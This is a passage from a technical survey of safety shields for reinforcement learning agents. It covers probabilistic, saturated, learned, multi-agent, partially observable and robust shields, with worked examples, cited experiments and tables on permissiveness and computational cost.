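| Risk after the choice | 0.5 · 0.19 + 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.145 | 0.5 · 0.271 + 0.5 · 0.19 = 0.2305 |
| Total | incurred risk 0.045 | incurred safety 0.0405 |
| Condition | at most 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 | at least 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071 |
| Decision | allow | block |

The optimistic shield never changes a safe policy. A policy's total risk above the minimum includes the increases along all its histories, so the increases along one history cannot exceed it. But the shield may allow unsafe policies. Suppose the truck makes the choice above and then always takes the second shortcut. After a detour (probability 0.5), the second shortcut adds 0.5 · 0.09 = 0.045 to the incurred risk, for a total of 0.09. After a first shortcut without a crash (probability 0.45), it adds 0.0405, for a total of 0.0855. Both totals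 are below 0.1, so the shield never intervenes, although the truck crashes with probability 0.2305. In the drone example, entering the storm at either site incurs a risk of exactly 0.5, the most the shield allows, so an agent that enters it at both sites always loses the drone.

The optimistic shield guarantees only what Heck and colleagues call weak safety, meaning that some safe policy could have made all the choices in the current history. The pessimistic shield is strongly safe but only weakly permissive, meaning that it intervenes only if an unsafe policy could have made the same choices so far. If the truck starts with a certain detour, its incurred safety is 0.081, and the shield then allows the second shortcut. The shield blocks the plan to take the first shortcut and then the detour, although both plans have a total risk of 0.19.

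### Saturated shields

Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if allowing any further policy would make it unsafe. In the drone example, one saturated shield allows the storm only at the left site and another allows it only at the right site. There are infinitely many others, because for any p between 0 and 1, a shield can let the agent enter the storm with probability at most p on the left and at most 1 − p on the right. The highest possible risk is then 0.5 · p + 0.5 · (1 − p) = 0.5. None of these shields allows everything that another allows.

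Saturated shields are maximal among the safe shields, but usually none of them is the greatest. Every MDP in which some policy meets the limit has at least one saturated shield, whereas a liveness requirement may not even have a maximal winning multi-strategy. The proof uses Zorn's lemma, a standard theorem of set theory, which guarantees a maximal safe shield if every increasing chain of safe shields can be combined into one safe shield. If the combined shield allowed an unsafe policy, that policy's probability of failure would exceed ν within some finite number of steps. Only finitely many histories are that short, so a single shield in the chain would already allow everything the policy does in them. That shield would then be unsafe, which contradicts the assumption that every shield in the chain is safe.

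The proof does not give a general algorithm for finding a saturated shield, nor does it determine which saturated shield the designer should choose. A shield that allows the storm only at the left site and one that allows it only at the right site are both saturated, but if the measurements at the right site are more valuable, the first is much worse for the agent. The optimistic shield allows a choice exactly when some saturated shield allows it, which explains why it is both so permissive and unsafe.

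### Building a shield from recorded behaviour

Heck and colleagues approach saturated shields step by step, using records of what an agent tried to do. Each record consists of a history and the choice that the agent proposed after it. The offline version works as follows:

1. Start with the classical shield, which allows only the safest actions in each state.
2. Take the next record and provisionally allow its choice after its history, along with the choices that lead up to it.
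3. Compute the highest probability of failure among all policies that the extended shield allows.
4. Keep the extension if this probability is at most ν, and discard it otherwise. Continue with the next record.

The third step works backwards from the longest histories. It takes the most dangerous choice allowed after each history and assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible once it leaves the recorded behaviour.

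The resulting shield agrees with some saturated shield on every record it has processed, but which one depends on the order of the records. If the drone's log first contains a flight into the left storm, the program accepts it and must then reject every record that is certain to enter the right storm. If the records come in the opposite order, the program allows the right storm and blocks the left one. An early record of little value can therefore use up the risk allowance required for a later one. Heck and colleagues suggest filtering the agent's choices through another shield first, to remove some of the less useful ones before the program processes them.

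The online version needs no log. It uses the classical shield in the first episode, and after each episode it processes the choices the agent proposed. It usually blocks a risky choice the first time the agent proposes it, but may allow it from the next episode on.

Updating the shield immediately would spare the agent a wait, but it breaks the guarantee. Suppose the drone starts with the classical shield and reaches the left site. Allowing the left storm is safe at that point, so the program adds it to the shield and the drone flies in. If chance had sent the drone to the right site, the program would have added the right storm for the same reason. An agent that always enters the storm would therefore never be stopped, and it would lose the drone with probability 1. Each shield the program uses is safe, but which one is in force depends on where chance sends the drone. Keeping the shield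 fixed during an episode prevents this.

A memoryless shield allows or blocks a choice based only on that choice and the current state. Each record therefore applies to every history that ends in the same state, so the shield can generalise from less data, but it may have to block more choices. With a limit of 0.2, a shield with memory can allow the truck to take either shortcut as long as it does not take both, whereas a memoryless shield that always allows one shortcut must always block the other. Memoryless shields are closely related to the multi-strategies with the lowest penalty, but the program builds them from recorded behaviour instead of optimising a score.

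### How much the new shields allow

Heck and colleagues tested the shields in four environments: the grid with the pit, two drone-delivery grids, and a power-management task where a device should serve as many requests as possible before its battery runs out. In each environment, they used a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid agent trained to prefer safe choices, and an agent that chose actions at random. They tested each agent under three risk limits, for a total of 36 combinations. The offline and memoryless shields learned from a million steps of the same agent's behaviour.

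The table shows the share of the greedy agent's actions that each shield allowed at a limit of 0.2. The additive δ-shield is a variant that compares risks by their difference instead of their ratio.

| Environment | Risk without shield | Classical | Additive δ | Online | Offline | Memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with pit (15 states) | 0.125 | 0.020 | 0.735 | 0.936 | 0.968 | 0.735 |
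| Power management (797) | 0.479 | 0.771 | about 1, unsafe | 0.870 | 0.908 | 0.924 |
| Drone (1,859) | 0.240 | 0.207 | about 1, unsafe | 0.538 | 0.656 | 0.239 |
| Drone (about 87,000) | 0.912 | 0.160 | 0.915 | 0.733 | 0.743 | 0.160 |

In the smaller drone environment, the classical shield allowed 20.7% of the agent's actions, the online shield 53.8% and the offline shield 65.6%. The offline shield used all of the allowed risk of 0.2, while the online shield used 0.16. In the grid with the pit, the agent was already safe without a shield, but both shields blocked a few actions that a strongly permissive shield would have allowed.

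The gains were much smaller elsewhere. In 19 of the 36 combinations, the best of the three constructed shields allowed less than five percentage points more than the classical one. Six of these involved timid agents for which the classical shield already allowed at least 98% of actions, so there was little to gain. But for the random agent in the larger drone environment, the share of actions allowed also rose only from 76.2% to 76.6% at a limit of 0.2. In the smaller drone environment, the online and offline shields allowed the random agent no more than the classical shield's 72.2%, while the memoryless shield allowed 81.2%. One likely reason is that a random agent rarely repeats a long history, so records of complete histories seldom apply again. In the grid with the pit, no safe shield allowed the greedy agent more than 2% of actions at a limit of 0.05.

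The additive δ-shield sometimes allowed more than the new shields while staying within the limit, as in the last row of the table. But it did not reliably stay within the limit, and with the random agent in the same environment it led to a risk of 0.101 when the limit was 0.05. The ratio-based δ-shield did no better than the classical shield, because all four environments have a policy with no risk.

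The optimistic and pessimistic shields were of little practical use in these tests. The pessimistic shield allowed almost exactly what the classical one did. The optimistic shield let the greedy agent in the larger drone environment fail with probability 0.586, although the limit was 0.2.

The constructed shields also need more computing power and memory than the classical one. In the smaller drone environment, the program made about 2,700 decisions per second with the classical shield, 1,600 with the offline one and 700 with the online one, including simulation time. The classical shield used 1.7 megabytes of extra memory, the offline one 229 and the online one 432. Longer episodes slow the online shield down, from 2,200 decisions per second with 10 steps per episode to 300 with 200 steps. In most tests, the offline shield came close to its final permissiveness after about 40,000 recorded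 steps, but it needed more for the greedy agent in the smaller drone environment.

### Agents that plan their risks

The impossibility theorem assumes that the agent reveals its plans to the shield only through its choices. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) avoids the problem by making the agent decide in advance how to divide its risk. Each state comes with a risk level q, which starts at the overall limit. When the agent acts, it also assigns a level to every possible next state. The probability-weighted average of these levels must not exceed q, and each level must be at least the unavoidable risk from its state.

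In the storm example, the drone starts with a level of 0.5. Before chance sends it to a site, the agent must assign each site a level, and the two levels can average at most 0.5. It can choose 1 for the left and 0 for the right, the reverse, or 0.5 for each. A drone that arrives with level q may enter the storm with probability at most q. The agent can still pick the more valuable site, but it can no longer plan to enter the storm with certainty at both.

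Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every memoryless policy in this extended MDP meets the limit. They also prove that, if the program knows the unavoidable risks exactly, the best of these policies earns as much reward as the best safe policy in the original MDP. If the program has only upper bounds on these risks, and some policy has a risk strictly below the limit, the reward approaches the optimum as the bounds become tighter.

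This restores the main benefit of a maximally permissive shield for a learner, but the guarantee differs from strong permissiveness. An existing policy that chooses only actions lacks the risk levels that specify how the agent intends to divide its risk, so the method suits agents that train with the shield from the start. The levels also make the problem larger. In six test environments with limits between 0.001 and 0.05, the shielded agent stayed safe throughout training but usually learned slightly more slowly than an unshielded one. It learned much more slowly in two tasks where the direct route to the goal was too close to lava.

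The method requires a model of everything that affects safety. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) replaces this model with a neural network that learns to estimate future costs. It limits the expected total cost instead of the probability of failure. If the agent's plan would exceed this limit, the shield mixes it with the action that has the lowest estimated cost. For example, suppose one action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, another has neither, and the expected cost may be at most 0.5. If the agent always chooses the first action, the shield makes it choose each with probability 0.5, which is the best policy within the limit. A shield that can only allow or block the first action would have to block it, and the agent would receive no reward.

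ProSh has weaker guarantees than the version with a model. The bound on the expected cost depends on the network's accuracy, so the agent may exceed the limit while the estimates are poor. In the experiments, however, it stayed within the limit during training. The proof that the best reward remains available covers only deterministic environments, where each action has a single outcome.

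## What happens with partial observation or several agents?

The proof that every winnable safety game has a greatest winning strategy assumes one controller that observes the exact state. A controller with incomplete information still has a greatest strategy if it knows its own past actions. Several agents with separate shields often have no greatest strategy, because actions that are safe individually may be unsafe together.

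### Two agents and one unsafe combination

Suppose two agents each choose a or b at the same moment, and only the joint choice (a, a) is unsafe. A central shield that controls both agents can allow the other three pairs. If each agent has its own shield and the shields cannot communicate, any action one shield allows can occur together with any action the other allows. At least one shield must therefore forbid a.

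| Shields | Agent 1 may choose | Agent 2 may choose | Possible pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | a or b, but not a if agent 2 chooses a | a or b, but not a if agent 1 chooses a | (a, b), (b, a), (b, b) |
| Separate, agent 2 gives way | a or b | b | (a, b), (b, b) |
| Separate, agent 1 gives way | b | a or b | (b, a), (b, b) |
| Separate, both give way | b | b | (b, b) |

When only one agent gives way, the shields are maximal, because allowing anything more would risk (a, a). There are two such solutions, and neither is the greatest, because each allows a pair that the other forbids. The saturated shields of the previous section are likewise maximal but not greatest.

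*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses the same example with a reward that favours one of the mixed pairs. If (a, b) earns the most, the agents can reach the best safe result when agent 2 gives way, but not when agent 1 does. A designer who doesn't know the reward therefore cannot tell which solution to build.

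Separate shields for each agent can allow only a product set, which contains every combination of one allowed action per agent. The three safe pairs are the union of two product sets but do not form one themselves, so the existence proof that combines all winning strategies into one fails here.

The loss can be much larger. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) mentions a rule that an even number of agents must pick a certain action. With ten agents and two actions each, 512 joint choices obey it. Separate shields can allow only one of these, because if any agent were free to choose between its two actions, switching from one to the other would make the even number odd.

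### A controller that does not see the exact state

A single controller with incomplete information can keep track of the set of states the system might be in. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, do this for partially observable MDPs, in which the agent receives an observation that may fit several states. If B is the current set of possible states, the agent takes action a and then observes z, the new set is

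B′ = { s′ : s′ ∈ T(s, a) for some s in B, and s′ can produce z }.

These sets become the states of a new safety game. A set is bad if it contains a bad state. The controller always knows the current set, so the new game has full observation, and the usual elimination procedure gives its greatest winning strategy. This strategy subsumes every winning multi-strategy that relies on the same information, because past actions and observations determine the set regardless of the strategy the controller followed.

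Under partial observation, the controller has to solve the game on sets of states it might be in, since it may have no winning strategy for a set even if it could win from each state in the set if it knew which one it was in. For example, if only "left" is safe in one state and only "right" in another, a controller that cannot tell the two apart has no safe action.

The resulting shield is maximally permissive for the available information, but it can be stricter than one with access to the full state. Carr and colleagues give the example of switching on a light, which is safe unless there is a gas leak. The shield must block this action if the agent doesn't know whether there is a leak, but can allow it if the agent first tests the air and finds no gas.

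A game with n states has up to 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets of states, which is over a million for 20 states. Carr and colleagues also require the agent to reach a goal with probability one. Finding a winning policy for such tasks is EXPTIME-complete, so every algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case. They still computed all their shields within a few minutes, using a solver for logical formulas. One task with 331 states took 19 seconds. Their definition requires a shield to allow only safe actions, but not necessarily all of them.

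Across six grid tasks with sparse rewards, an unshielded agent violated the safety requirement in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes, while a shielded agent never did. The shield also sped up learning in most tasks, but made little difference in one where the agent must escape a faster robot. In that task, the shield rarely blocked anything useful, and the agent could scan the grid to narrow down where the robot was.

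In another experiment, the agent committed 1,867 violations during training when the shield was switched off suddenly after 1,000 episodes, but only 27 when it was applied with a gradually falling probability. Agents can therefore learn much of what a shield enforces if they lose it slowly.

Another way to limit the computation is to keep the sets of possible states small. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) uses sub-shields that cap the number of possible states. If a shield enforces such a cap by blocking actions, it may also rule out safe behaviour that would leave the agent less sure which state it is in.

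### When the controller does not know what happened

The construction with sets fails if the controller allows several actions and does not learn which one occurred. This can happen in supervisory control, where a supervisor may be unable to observe some events.

Suppose a worker can switch on a heater under a tank. A supervisor can lock the switch, but no sensor shows whether the heater is on. Later a bell rings, and the worker may want to open the tank, which is dangerous only if the heater is on. The supervisor can also lock the lid.

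If the supervisor leaves the switch unlocked, it must lock the lid after the bell. If it locks the switch, it can leave the lid unlocked. The first policy allows heating and the second allows opening, but allowing both would risk an accident. There are therefore two maximal supervisors and no greatest one.

The set of possible states after the bell depends on what the supervisor allowed earlier, even though it observes the same thing in both cases. Allowing more at the start makes the later state less certain, which forces the supervisor to forbid more afterwards. With a sensor on the heater, the supervisor could leave the switch unlocked and lock the lid only if the worker had used the switch. This policy would allow everything that either of the others allows.

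A pre-shield has the same problem if it isn't told which allowed action the agent picked. A post-shield avoids the problem because every action passes through the shield.

### Observations that arrive late

Delayed observation is a special case of incomplete information in which the controller knows its own actions, so a greatest strategy still exists. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) shows how to compute shields for a known maximum delay of δ steps. The shield knows the state from δ steps ago and stores the δ actions taken since then.

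The car from the earlier sections is again in front of a wall, but its distance is observed one round late. The last observed distance was 3, and the controller has since chosen speed 1. The car is now at distance 2, or 1 if the road pushed it. At distance 2 it could safely keep its speed, but at distance 1 it must stop. The shield cannot distinguish these two cases, so it allows only stopping.

The size of the game can grow exponentially with the delay, because every sequence of pending actions may need separate treatment. Cano Córdoba and colleagues therefore solve the game for a delay of 0, then 1, then 2 and so on. If the controller cannot win from a state with a short delay, it cannot win from that state with a longer one either, so the program can discard the state before the next round. For a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing, computing the shield took 0.8 seconds without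 a delay and 119 seconds with a delay of three half-second steps.

In another experiment, a robot collected treasures on a grid while a child chased it. The shield had to prevent collisions. These are averages over 100 runs of 2,000 steps:

| Delay in steps | Treasures collected | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.5 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 34.3 | 107.5 |
| 2 | 31.5 | 114.1 |
| 3 | 26.8 | 122.0 |

With a delay of three steps, the robot collected 37% less treasure. The shield had to keep the robot further from the child's last known position, because the child could have moved since then. No safe shield with the same delay could allow more actions in this model.

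When the shields in the table block an action, they replace it with the one that keeps the robot the most steps away from an unsafe state, averaged over the states it might currently be in. The researchers also tried preferring states from which the controller could tolerate the longest delay. The two rules usually picked the same action and led to similar scores, but the distance rule requires less computation.

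### Splitting a central shield

Some early shields for several agents were assigned to regions of the map instead of to agents. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021), each of these "factored" shields monitors one region, and an agent can cross a border only if the shields on both sides allow it. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that such shields also reject valid moves at the borders, which leaves agents stuck.

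Melcer and colleagues instead split a central shield into one shield per agent, which then needs no communication. For each state of the central shield and each observation, their program works as follows:

1. Choose one safe joint action, and allow each agent its part of it.
2. Consider another action for one of the agents. Allow it if every joint action it would make possible is safe.
3. Repeat step 2 until every action of every agent has had its turn.

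In the example with a and b, suppose the program starts with (b, b). If it considers agent 1 first, it allows a for agent 1 and later rejects a for agent 2. The program therefore gives priority to whichever agent it considers first.

The program also rejects an action if the agents could no longer work out the central shield's next state from what they observe. If the central shield already allows only product sets and every agent can always work out its state, the separate shields are maximally permissive. Otherwise, Melcer and colleagues guarantee only that the separate shields are safe and allow at least one joint action.

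The loss was small in the experiments. In grid worlds where two agents with five moves each must not collide, the central shield allowed an average of 23.30 of the 25 joint actions, and the separate shields allowed 22.07. But the separate shields are stricter mainly when the agents are close together, which is also when coordination matters most.

In most of these grid worlds, the agents earned similar rewards with either type of shield. In a task where the agents had momentum but saw only their relative positions, those with separate shields earned 82.8 and those with the central shield earned 70.9, although the central shield was slightly more permissive. A likely reason is that a central shield may allow an agent's action and later block it because of something another agent did, which seems random to an agent that learns independently.

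### Agents that observe different things

The 2022 method requires all agents to see the same safety-relevant information. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) drops this requirement. No algorithm can solve the general problem in every case, so the paper's algorithm sometimes fails to find a shield even when one exists.

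One of their examples shows why the choices for different states depend on each other. In state s₀ two agents must choose the same action, and in state s₁ they must choose different ones. Only agent 1 can tell the states apart. If agent 1 always chooses a, agent 2 would have to choose a in s₀ and b in s₁, which it cannot do. If agent 2 always chooses a, agent 1 can choose a in s₀ and b in s₁. A program that picks a maximal product set for each state separately may therefore leave an agent with no allowed action.

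Their program lists all maximal product sets for every state and passes them to a solver for logical formulas. The solver picks one set per state so that each agent has at least one allowed action after every observation. This was the only method that worked in a task where two agents can see only neighbouring cells, unless one of them uses a flashlight that then has to recharge. The table gives the average reward, with safety violations per 100 episodes in brackets for agents without a shield:

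| Grid and recharge time | Separate shields, no memory | Separate shields, one step of memory | Central shield | No shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 by 6, 3 steps | 65.4 | 74.9 | 84.7 | 83.4 (7.2) |
| 6 by 6, 6 steps | −23.8 | 30.0 | 76.9 | 83.5 (5.5) |
| 10 by 10, 2 steps | −52.4 | 57.2 | 16.9 | 43.2 (6.9) |

On the small grid, separate shields reduced reward much more when the flashlight took longer to recharge. One step of memory helped because an agent that has just seen the other knows for a moment where a collision is possible. On the large grid, separate shields with memory did better than the central shield, though results with the central shield varied widely between runs.

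*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) gives each local shield a longer memory. In its most extreme example, two agents are blind, so a shield that depends only on the current observation is useless because the observation never changes. But if both shields count steps and follow a plan that the designer fixed in advance, the agents reach their targets without colliding.

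Yang and Yoshida's program picks a product set with as many safe joint actions as possible. In the example with a and b, two sets tie with two pairs each, so an arbitrary rule has to break the tie. The largest set may also exclude the joint action that has the highest reward.

One experiment tested two shields on randomly moving agents. On a 4-by-4 grid with nine obstacles, two agents without a shield collided in 73% of runs. The more permissive shield prevented all collisions, and agents that could see two cells away reached their targets in 93% of runs. Blind agents reached them in only 30%, and in another 33% of runs the shield reached a point where it could not guarantee that any action was safe. The stricter shield never failed in this way, but it mostly kept the agents where they were, and they reached their targets in only about 5% of runs.

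### Shields that rely on other agents' promises

Computing a central shield first may be impossible because the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of agents. In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) compute each agent's shield directly from the part of the state that the agent observes.

Their main example is a line of cars in which each car must keep its distance from the one in front. A car in the middle has no safe strategy on its own, because the car behind might hit it and it could then no longer control its distance to the car ahead. The researchers solve this by assigning responsibilities from back to front. The last car's shield guarantees that the car will not hit the one ahead. The next car's shield can rely on this guarantee and gives one of its own, and so on. Each shield relies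 only on guarantees earlier in the order, which rules out circular reasoning.

For three cars, the researchers stopped computing a central shield after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. On a smaller version of the problem, the central shield took 78 minutes to compute and the separate shields took 3 seconds. Separate shields for ten cars and the full range of distances took 6.5 seconds, because the same shield works for every car.

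Brorholt and colleagues acknowledge that a central shield may permit more behaviour than separate shields, but they do not measure how much more. Their second example, a network of ten chemical production units, shows one reason why separate shields can permit less. The overall requirement is that no tank overflows and that the two tanks supplying consumers never run empty. To make separate shields possible, the researchers require that none of the ten tanks ever runs empty. This forbids emptying any of the other eight, even when the consumers would still receive enough.

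Adalat and colleagues let agents rely on each other's promises without a fixed order. A contract gives each agent a rule it promises to follow. A program accepts the contract only if the rules together imply the overall safety requirement and the agents can follow them all forever, each choosing independently from its own set of allowed actions. The program checks all the rules together, so agents can safely rely on each other's promises even when the reliance is mutual.

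In one test, two agents stand on pressure plates to hold doors open while a third runs to a goal. The runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. Unless the other two promise to stay on their plates, the runner's shield has to keep it away from the doors, since they might close behind it. If the contract requires the others to stay, the runner can go through. In three of the six test environments, separate shields for the original requirement existed only if the agents could rely on such promises.

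Since there may be no greatest contract, the program builds a library of acceptable ones. During training, a selection algorithm tries them and favours those that lead to high rewards. In the example with a and b, one contract has agent 2 avoid a and another has agent 1 avoid a, and the rewards show which is better. Adalat and colleagues prove that the best policy available in the library gets as much reward as the best safe policy, provided that at least one contract allows the latter.

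The library may not contain such a contract. In the largest environments, the program examined up to 12,001 candidates and accepted at most 390. A stricter contract can also be better than one that allows more actions, because it can make it easier for agents to learn to coordinate. All agents must follow the same contract for a whole episode. If each agent instead followed the contract that lets it choose a, they could jointly choose (a, a).

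## What does maximal permissiveness cost?

A maximally permissive shield takes time and memory to compute and can be large to store. It also lets the agent go right up to the edge of W, where an error in the model can cause a failure. A less permissive shield can reduce all three problems, but it is not automatically safer.

### Computing the winning region

The elimination procedure takes time roughly proportional to the number of states times the number of actions. Permissiveness adds almost nothing to this, because the procedure finds W in any case and the program then only has to check each action once. (Multi-strategies with the lowest penalty, by contrast, can be NP-hard to find, and the counters for parity objectives can make a game far larger.)

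The difficulty is the number of states, which multiplies with every quantity the state must include. Three quantities with 100 values each give a million states, and six give a trillion.

Cano and colleagues study this growth for vehicles that must respect limits on speed, acceleration and further rates of change. If sₜ is the position at time t and positions are one time unit apart, the first three rates are

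- speed: sₜ − sₜ₋₁
- acceleration: sₜ − 2sₜ₋₁ + sₜ₋₂
- jerk, the change in acceleration: sₜ − 3sₜ₋₁ + 3sₜ₋₂ − sₜ₋₃

A limit of order k therefore depends on k + 1 positions, of which the shield needs to store only k, as explained earlier.

Storing fewer than k positions is not always enough. The proof uses the corridor game from the first section, which a controller can win if it remembers the last k states but not if it remembers only k − 1. The researchers number the cells of that game and treat the numbers as positions. The last k + 1 positions determine the rates of change up to order k, and those rates and the current position determine all k + 1 positions. A designer can therefore express any rule about k + 1 successive positions, including the rule of the corridor game, as a limit on rates of change. The controller needs k positions only in the worst case, since a limit that the vehicle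 can never reach requires no memory.

The algorithm that stores k positions takes time O(|S|ᵏ⁺¹ · |A|), where |S| is the number of positions and |A| the number of actions. A 41-by-41 grid has 1,681 positions, which form about 4.8 billion sequences of three and 8 trillion sequences of four. Most of these are physically impossible. In one benchmark, the vehicle moves between zero and five cells along each axis per step, so at most 36 positions can follow any given one. That leaves at most 2.2 million sequences of three and 78 million of four. Cano and colleagues prove that skipping the impossible sequences does not change the shield's decisions in any sequence that can occur.

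Their second algorithm solves the limits in increasing order:

1. Find the positions from which the controller can avoid all obstacles.
2. Consider a pair of positions only if its second position survived step 1, and only with the actions still allowed there. Remove the pairs that break the speed limit or from which the controller cannot keep to it.
3. Do the same for sequences of three positions, using the surviving pairs, and continue up to the highest limit.

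This gives the same maximally permissive strategy. If the controller can respect all the limits after some sequence of positions, it can also respect the lower limits after the same sequence with its oldest position removed. Each step therefore discards only sequences that later steps would have to discard anyway.

The researchers ran their tests on a laptop and stopped each computation after 60 seconds:

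| Highest limit and setting | Storing k + 1 positions | Storing k positions | Level by level | Discarded before the last level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jerk, 41-by-41 grid | 39.7 s | 1.92 s | 1.37 s | 0% |
| Fourth rate, large grid | over 60 s | 48.1 s | 19.1 s | 89.7% |
| Fourth rate, larger grid | over 60 s | over 60 s | 24.3 s | 89.7% |
| Fourth rate, larger grid, faster vehicle, looser limits | over 60 s | over 60 s | over 60 s | 0% |
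| Fifth rate, 21-by-21 grid | 52.8 s | 8.1 s | 2.54 s | 90.0% |
| Fifth rate, 21-by-21 grid, other limits | 46.5 s | 5.44 s | 6.52 s | 58.7% |

In the first row, storing one position fewer also reduced memory use from 2,420 to 220 megabytes. Solving the limits level by level helps most when the lower limits rule out many sequences. In the fifth row, this method reduced memory use further, from 789 to 132 megabytes.

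The computation time depends strongly on the details of the problem. In the fourth row, the vehicle is faster and the limits are looser than in the third, so the lower limits rule out almost no sequences, and even the level-by-level method takes more than 60 seconds, compared with 24 in the third row. The timeouts do not show that these shields are impractical, since a designer may need to do the computation only once and could let it run for longer than a minute.

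### Storing the strategy

The simplest way to store a shield is a table that lists the allowed actions for every state. A decision tree is usually much smaller. It applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the state, such as whether the distance is at most 1, and each series ends in a leaf that lists the allowed actions for all states that reach it.

Sets of actions are harder to compress into a decision tree than single actions, because states can share a leaf only if they allow exactly the same actions. In the example of the car in front of a wall, suppose each question in the tree compares the distance or the speed with a number. A tree for the maximally permissive strategy then needs five questions and six leaves. A tree for one safe strategy needs only one question, whether the speed is 2. If it is, the car slows to 1, and otherwise it chooses speed 0. But a car that follows this strategy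 stops as soon as it can and never moves again.

Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues (2021), in *dtControl 2.0*, report the same effect in a cruise-control model, where a car must follow another one closely without hitting it. They compare several ways to store a safe strategy:

| Form of storage | Size | What the car may do |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 418 megabytes | all safe actions |
| Binary decision diagram, which tests single bits | 1,448 nodes | all safe actions |
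| Decision tree with standard questions | 987 nodes | all safe actions |
| Decision tree with one action per state | 3 nodes | only brake, down to the minimum speed |
| Decision tree with questions from physics | 11 nodes | all safe actions |

Giving up permissiveness shrinks the decision tree from 987 nodes to 3, but nothing then keeps the car close to the one in front. Better questions at the nodes reduce the tree to 11 nodes without giving up any permissiveness. These questions come from the equations of motion and combine several quantities, whereas a standard question uses a single quantity or a weighted sum. The 11-node tree was easy enough to read that the researchers found a bug in the original model. However, an expert has to suggest suitable questions.

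Trees with one action per state can still be large. The tool's tree had 97 nodes for a traffic model with 16.6 million states, but 31,499 nodes for a truck with a trailer, which has 1.4 million states. Reducing each state's set of allowed actions to one always preserves safety, but it can break a liveness requirement, because the remaining action might be the one that lets a robot wait forever.

A designer can also give up only part of the permissiveness. Ashok, Kretinsky and colleagues (2019), in *SOS*, merge two neighbouring leaves if they have at least one action in common, and keep only the common actions. (Standard tree-learning programs would keep the actions that most states in the leaf allow, which could be unsafe in the others.) They then search for the best strategy within the reduced sets and store it as a new tree. These are their results for a cruise-control model, where the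 cost measures the distance to the car in front over time:

| Merging | Nodes in the final tree | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,713 | 2,627 |
| One round | 1,725 | 3,618 |
| Two rounds | 1,267 | 4,240 |
| Two rounds, and no splitting of groups below 100 states | 877 | 14,292 |

Halving the tree raises the cost by 61%, and reducing it to a third makes the cost more than five times as high. In a model of a two-room heating system, one mild restriction reduced the tree from 543 to 497 nodes and the cost from 2,096 to 1,989. The researchers suspect that the optimisation worked better because it had fewer strategies to search. The evidence is weak, since several other mild restrictions in the same model increased the cost.

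The designer can often avoid this tradeoff by using the full set of safe actions during training and storing only the resulting policy. In the first row of the table, for example, a tree with 2,713 nodes exactly represents a cruise-control strategy that was originally a list of almost six million entries. Storing only the policy works if it is final and small enough to write as a tree. An agent that keeps learning, or whose policy is a large neural network, still needs the shield at runtime.

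### At the edge of the winning region

The maximally permissive strategy is maximal only for the model used to compute it. It lets the agent enter every state in the winning region W, including states where a single outcome missing from the model would be fatal. An agent that maximises reward will enter those states whenever doing so increases its reward.

In the model, the road pushes the car at most one cell further than its speed. At distance 2 and speed 1, the car can therefore move at most two cells, so the shield lets it keep its speed. If the real road can push it two cells further, the car may move three cells and hit the wall.

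A designer who suspects this can add the stronger push to the model and solve the game again. The state with distance 2 and speed 2 is then lost as well, and the new shield allows 21 of the 42 choices instead of 26. It never lets the car speed up to 2, and it makes a car at distance 2 and speed 1 stop. These restrictions can reduce the agent's reward. In the earlier task, which rewarded the agent for reaching distance 1, it earned 0.729 under the original shield. If the road never pushes the car, the new shield stops it at distance 2 and the agent earns nothing.

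The new shield is again maximally permissive, but for a model with more possible outcomes. Removing actions in some other way would not necessarily help. For example, at distance 2 and current speed 1, a shield that allowed only speed 1 would be stricter than the original, but a two-cell push would still cause a crash. For the same reason, merging leaves to save storage does not make a shield more robust to errors in the model.

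### Learning a model without a margin

Early work on shields for unknown environments gave up the safety guarantee to let the agent explore. Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) start without a model in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*. Their program learns an automaton from the agent's experience, treats situations as the same if they have led to similar results for long enough, and regularly rebuilds the shield. The shield allows every action that the automaton has no record of. It guarantees safety only once the automaton covers everything the real system can do.

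In a car-racing task, this shield reduced the number of training episodes in which the car spun off the road by about 77%. In a grid with two robots, episodes with violations fell only from 6,996 to 5,623, and the average reward of the final policy fell from 0.37 to 0.07. Waga and colleagues think the program wrongly classified some useful actions as dangerous. A learned model without a margin can therefore allow some dangerous actions while blocking useful ones. The method lengthened training by up to two and a half hours.

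### Allowing for uncertain probabilities

Newer methods estimate how wrong the model could be and block actions accordingly. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend the method from 2025 in which an agent divides its permitted risk among the possible next states. The original method needs accurate transition probabilities, while the new one needs only a range for each. If q is the agent's current risk level and q(s′) the level it assigns to the next state s′, a chosen action must satisfy

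max over all P within the ranges of Σ P(s′) · q(s′) ≤ q.

Suppose the agent's risk level is 0.1, and an action has an estimated 0.08 probability of leading to failure and is otherwise harmless. A shield that uses this estimate allows the action. If the true probability could be anywhere between 0.05 and 0.12, the robust shield uses 0.12. The agent may then take the action with a probability of at most 0.1/0.12, or about 83%, provided it takes a risk-free action otherwise.

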